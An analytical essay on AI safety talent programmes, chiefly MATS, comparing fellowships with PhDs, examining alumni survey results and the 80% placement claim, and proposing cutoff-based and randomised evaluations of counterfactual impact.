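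*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who quit a German PhD in AI safety, described other advantages of working at a company. People inside companies soon hear which safety problems are urgent and can put their solutions to use. Academics are further from those problems and often choose topics that will make a popular paper. They also have less computing power and can't look inside the most advanced models. The writer recommended trying a fellowship, an internship or a job before a PhD.

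Some of these advantages depend more on the mentor than on the type of programme. A PhD student supervised by a well-known safety researcher can get an equally trusted reference and work on the same problems. The writer also told a reader that access to computing power was only a "medium-sized deal". Academics can test many ideas on smaller models, though someone with more resources may have to repeat the work at a larger scale.

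Gleave, Ortega and McGowan's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* mainly reflects the opinions of Adam Gleave, a safety researcher and founder who enjoyed his own PhD. He argued that a PhD, though longer than a fellowship, is usually the best training for a research lead, someone who can develop a new agenda and supervise others on it. Testing an idea may take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell immediately whether it is promising, so a student who brings a new idea every week gets feedback about 26 times as often. Over several years, the student learns to predict the mentor's judgement and eventually to disagree with it.

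Gleave thought most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, which adds up to 130 hours over a five-year PhD. MATS's minimum of an hour a week gives a fellow 12 hours in a twelve-week programme, or about 64 if weekly meetings continue through a 12-month extension. Fellows can get more frequent advice than that PhD student, but they have much less time to act on it, fail and try again. The shorter time matters because Teichman named research taste as perhaps the most essential skill that employers found missing, and even the writer who quit a PhD agreed that doctoral students can build it by having ideas and watching them fail.

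Gleave and colleagues didn't think most people in AI safety should do a PhD. They argued that someone who wants to become an excellent research engineer will learn faster on a great team, that PhDs do little to teach students whether a result matters for safety, and that many students suffer from poor mental health. One reader objected that many PhDs teach bad methods and sometimes even reward fraud. Gleave told students to avoid supervisors who do this, but argued that an ordinary PhD still trains students to compare their results with a baseline, repeat their experiments and report how uncertain they are. He often found these habits missing from the work of safety researchers who had neither a PhD nor close mentoring.

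Whether a PhD takes too long depends on how soon AI will transform research and how much the training improves someone's work. One commenter supposed that a PhD might triple the quality of a person's research. If a fellow trains for one year and a PhD student for five, and we ignore anything they produce while training, then in the *T* years before AI transforms research, the fellow contributes *T* − 1 units of research and the PhD student 3(*T* − 5). The PhD is therefore better if *T* is more than seven. If it improves quality by only half, the break-even point is 13 years.

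Those figures understate the value of a PhD, because students do research while they learn. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* compares a PhD to an entry-level research job. If each year of training on either route counts as half a year of ordinary research, the break-even points fall to six and nine years. In January 2026, Kidd's central estimate for artificial general intelligence was 2033, with a 20% chance by 2028. On that central estimate, someone starting in early 2027 would have about six years. The two routes would then be roughly equal if a PhD triples research quality, and the fellowship would be better if the gain is smaller. The date is very uncertain, but a student who comes to expect it sooner can leave the PhD early.

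MATS's staff rarely argue against degrees. MATS advises people who want to strengthen their applications to consider a master's or PhD in AI safety with a strong supervisor. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that staying in academia through a PhD was a strong option for many people, and about 15% of fellows already have a PhD. He also said that fellows with previous research experience do much better on average, so MATS benefits from training universities have already provided.

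People can also do a fellowship and then a PhD. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024, was aimed partly at people who had just finished MATS or ARENA, a technical bootcamp, and had no clear plans. It presents applying as a low-commitment way to keep the option open, since applicants have most of a year to decide whether to start. A fellowship can help applicants get in, because good PhD programmes want strong letters from established researchers who have supervised their work.

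Nobody appears to have compared fellowships with PhDs directly. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has no matching group of PhD students, and Clay left open how fellows' academic backgrounds affect their careers. A fair comparison would need to start with equally able people, perhaps applicants who had offers of both, and follow them for most of a decade, because a PhD student may take five years to finish and several more to show whether they can lead research.

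## What became of MATS alumni, and whether MATS made the difference

MATS has followed its alumni for several years, but it has never published a comparison with similar people who didn't attend. Its fullest account is a survey from early to mid 2024. The 72 respondents made up 46% of alumni from the first four cohorts, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40%, and a PhD for 20%.

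Of the respondents, 78% said they were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Independent research can be precarious. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Just over half of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first interview. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If the others accepted offers at the same rate, the total would be about 25 people.

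More than half of the alumni didn't reply, so the true figures could be very different. The 72 who replied were 46% of the total, which implies about 157 alumni, and 56 of the 72 said they were working on alignment. The share of all alumni working on alignment would be 36% if none of the other 85 were, 63% if half were, and 90% if all were. Both extremes are unlikely. The true share was probably below the 78% found among respondents, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

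The figure for capabilities work depends on even fewer people. MATS first reported 7% (five respondents), then corrected this to 1.4% (one). Two of the five had not completed the programme in the period the survey covered, and another two had answered in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics. Kidd explained in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that including those two would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but would be misleading because MATS had also left out several other late replies. He was right not to add only the late replies that raised the figure. Even so, MATS knew of three alumni in capabilities work, and that number would have doubled if three of those who never replied were also doing it.

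### What alumni credited to MATS

About 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. MATS also reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. That must mean 78% of those who had published, or about 38 people, which is roughly half of all respondents. MATS didn't report how many people chose each answer, and this matters because someone who thinks a paper had a 90% chance of appearing anyway can truthfully say that it "possibly" depended on MATS.

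The other fellows were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value for 82% of respondents, compared with 72% for mentorship. The less useful mentors generally had little time or little experience of mentoring. Most respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS, but 15% had made none of the kinds of connection the survey asked about.

MATS also asked alumni whether it had done any harm. One said they would otherwise have spent more time learning to code, and another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. A third said the experience had been slightly negative overall because it made them feel they had no place in the field. These are only a few people, but anyone MATS put off AI safety altogether was probably among the least likely to reply.

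A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned web analysis of MATS's data, lists what respondents thought had helped them: better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Its employment figures are hard to believe, since they put every respondent from one recent cohort at a frontier lab. The analysis warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on MATS's impact.

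### One cohort from start to finish

The retrospectives on single cohorts give more detail about fellows' time at MATS. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants and placed them with 20 mentors. Fellows rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.2 out of 10. They thought their technical depth had improved by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, and their research taste by 1.4.

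Mentors judged what 56 of the fellows could achieve within a year. They thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab, and 16% could found a research organisation.

Fifty fellows applied for the extension that followed, which ran from April to July 2024, and MATS accepted 36. MATS found that about 75% of the 36 published results in some form, including blog posts and code. It reports the share with a peer-reviewed paper in two inconsistent ways, which work out to about 15 or 21 of the 36. Many fellows said that ten weeks was too short to finish a project, so the extension was often the only part of MATS in which they produced work they could show to others.

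Career outcomes were less encouraging. About five months after the extension, 18 of the 36 answered a follow-up. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and four were doing some work related to it. Six of the 18 were independent researchers, four were doing PhDs, and one had co-founded an organisation, Decode Research. Three were unemployed, which MATS called a partial failure of how it prepared people to leave. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded. One person did join a lab, in a technical job outside safety.

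This is hard to reconcile with the mentors' view that 41% could get an offer from a lab's safety team. The two groups don't match exactly, since a lab might have hired some fellows straight after the main programme, and half of those on the extension didn't answer. But the mentors were judging ability, and if they were right, the main obstacle for these fellows was the shortage of posts, and better training would not have helped them much.

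### Where the 80% figure comes from

MATS now advertises a higher figure than the survey's. When it invited applications for its ninth programme, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active organisations in the field. When it advertised the summer 2026 cohort, it dropped the 2025 limit and wrote that "about 80% of alumni" worked directly in the field. The second claim covers people who had finished only months earlier, with much less time to find work. MATS doesn't explain in either post how it arrived at the number.

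The 80% figure probably comes from looking alumni up. In 2024, Kidd wrote that MATS was separately researching where each of its alumni had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. He said MATS would share the results. This method largely solves the problem of missing replies, so the 80% may well be more reliable than the 78%. But someone still has to decide whether a PhD student, an unfunded independent researcher, or an engineer who makes a lab's products less harmful counts as working in AI safety. Clay made these decisions by eye when he compiled his records of nine fellowships. He found that a similar share of people had stayed in the field, and estimated that about 30 of the fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

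MATS has also said that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If that ratio and the 80% describe the same people, about 10% of alumni work on capabilities, seven times the share in the survey. Some alumni may have changed jobs since 2024, or capabilities work may be defined differently in the two counts. Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was preparing an updated impact analysis, which could explain the difference, but MATS does not appear to have published it by early December.

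### Who would have got there anyway

Even a perfect record of alumni careers would not show MATS's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited what 17 of the field's talent programmes had published about their results. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. None had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She considered MATS one of the most transparent of the 17.

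Thomas-Walters argued that a fellow's new job makes the field larger only if the fellow would not have found work in AI safety without the programme and the employer would not have filled the post with someone equally good. Suppose 100 fellows find jobs in AI safety. If 60 of them would have done so anyway, the programme brought in 40. If employers would have filled 30 of those 40 posts with equally good people, the field has gained ten researchers.

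MATS has some evidence on the first condition. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, it asked fellows what they would be doing if MATS didn't exist. Of those fellows, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said the same with a mentor, and 21% said working at a technology company outside alignment. Fellows could give more than one answer, but up to 37% expected to be doing alignment research that winter anyway. This is better evidence than the alumni survey because fellows answered before they had any success to explain, but it doesn't show where they would have been two years later.

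Thomas-Walters also noted that 30% of alumni in the survey said they would have attended without a stipend. She thought people this motivated were the most likely to have entered the field anyway, and that MATS might be reporting the results of good selection as an effect of the programme. MATS has attributed most of its expected impact to identifying and developing the most promising applicants, which leaves open how much comes from selection and how much from training. But the stipend answers could also favour MATS, since people will give up more pay for a programme that helps them more. Alumni were answering with hindsight, as MATS pointed out, and some had savings or jobs to go back to.

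Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, has surveyed people already in the field about how they got there. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that over 60% of several hundred respondents named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* relies partly on the same team's surveys. One advantage of these surveys is that no single programme chose the respondents. But people who remember a programme as decisive can't know whether, without it, another would have reached them later.

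There is much less evidence about the second condition, since only employers could supply it. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers what they would have done if the fellow hadn't applied, and who the other finalists were. Their answers matter more when supervisors are scarce and many fellows compete for each post, as in 2026, or if MATS helps mainly by giving people a better CV and a trusted reference. A CV and a reference can decide which candidate gets a post without adding to the number of good researchers, though they do save employers time. Alumni who start organisations are the clearest exception, because they create posts. Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without it. Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded the research organisation Timaeus, thought its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

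### Comparing applicants near the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposed testing the first condition with applicants whom MATS and similar programmes had already turned down. The method, regression discontinuity, compares applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff, who may be almost equally good although only those above it get in.

A programme would choose an outcome and a date, such as working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. It would use public profiles and publication records to find out what each past applicant went on to do, then plot the outcome against their application scores. Stronger applicants should do better on both sides of the admission cutoff, so the line should rise gradually. If it also jumps at the cutoff, the size of the jump is the estimated effect of the programme on people near the cutoff. Applicants wouldn't need to answer a survey,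 but the programme would need their consent or a documented legal basis for using their data.

The comparison works only if luck largely decides the order of applicants near the cutoff. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), another unsigned analysis of MATS's data, suggests that luck might. In three recent cohorts, the information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows.

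MATS has no single cutoff, however. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and roughly 600 of those on the empirical track reached the final stage on the basis of a composite score. The cutoff for that stage would be useless for this purpose, because mentors almost never ranked the people who had only just passed it. Offers depend on a later step, when each stream ranks its own applicants. MATS made about 120 offers that summer and put 63 people on waiting lists. A study would have to compare the lowest-ranked people each stream accepted with the highest-ranked people it didn't, and then combine the results across streams.

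This leaves few people to compare. Suppose 80% of those just above the cutoffs end up in AI safety, compared with 65% of those just below. With 30 people on each side, the margin of error on that 15-point gap is about 22 points, so the study could easily miss a real effect. With 150 on each side, the margin falls to about ten points. MATS could reach 150 by combining five cohorts of that size, but smaller programmes would have to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters recommended.

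The result would apply only to people near the cutoff, so it could help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it might miss most of a programme's value. Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said that the three best participants in a group of 15 often had more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to those who barely get in. This argument is plausible for finding a job, but less so for founding an organisation, which depends more on meeting the right people at the right time. A study that counted jobs would also understate the impact of founders, by counting the founder of Apollo Research as just one more person employed.

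The proposed study could find a jump at the cutoff even if the field had gained nobody. If a fellow and a rejected applicant compete for the same post and the fellow gets it because of MATS, the study would count one success and one failure. Without MATS, the rejected applicant might have got the post instead, and the same number of people would be employed. The study therefore can't replace the questions to employers.

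### Kidd's replies

Kidd answered that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that whether it is the deciding factor in their being hired matters less. MATS deliberately chooses the strongest applicants and gives them everything they need. He assumed that applicants with a better option would take it, since MATS pays modestly and is less prestigious than a full-time job at a safety organisation. He had earlier suggested that without programmes like MATS, junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails, while organisations would still struggle to grow.

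As evidence, he cited the 2024 survey, in which 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters thought that treating speed as MATS's goal made her study easier, because the time someone takes to find a first job is simple to measure. If fellows find work in six months and near-misses take 18, MATS has saved each fellow a year, even if everyone eventually finds a job.

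A commenter familiar with global health research wanted stronger evidence and suggested that MATS choose one cohort at random from among its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors, not MATS's staff, decide whom to accept. Mentors are volunteers, he said, and MATS can't make them take someone they don't want. He added that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, and that the best mentors want to work only with the most talented people. He regarded mentors as MATS's most important client.

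Kidd also thought the results of a randomised trial would come too late. MATS's most valuable outcomes, such as new organisations, senior appointments and research that defines a field, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. He expected artificial general intelligence within a few years and compared the situation to wartime. He therefore thought that every cohort counted, and that giving the best mentors even slightly weaker fellows could do lasting damage. He expected a trial to be useful mainly for comparing fellowships with other ways of spending money, or for helping MATS's staff decide whether they should be doing something else. The commenter replied that it could also show which parts of the programme worked, for instance if fellows found more jobs but not better ones.

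How much of mentors' time a random cohort would waste depends on how well they can rank applicants. If they can reliably tell the 100th best from the 150th, choosing between those two by lottery would waste some of it. If they can't, a lottery limited to applicants whom a mentor rates about equally would waste very little, and wouldn't affect the mentor's clear favourites. Kidd's objection is strong against randomising a whole cohort but much weaker against this kind of lottery.

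Kidd said that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by MATS or its funders, and that he would pay for an organisation to do this across AI safety if he had no conflict of interest. But he said the evaluators would need to understand the field's strategy, and such people are hard to hire. He also said that the goal is to reduce existential risk, which nobody can observe directly, and that counting jobs or papers instead may be misleading. He added that Coefficient Giving had made several detailed investigations of MATS but had never published them. Readers thought this missed the benefits of public evidence, which applicants, other programmes and donors could use and criticise.

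Thomas-Walters replied that the wartime comparison supported her design. A study of past applicants wouldn't randomise anyone, ask mentors to take fellows they didn't want, or make any cohort worse. It would also avoid most of the wait, because by December 2026 the 366 people MATS turned away from the winter 2023–24 cohort had had nearly three years to find work in the field or give up. The commenter who had proposed the randomised cohort also supported this study, but worried that a programme could run it privately and release the results only if they were favourable. Thomas-Walters recommended publishing the definitions and planned analysis before anyone saw the data, and having careers classified by someone who didn't know which applicants had been accepted.
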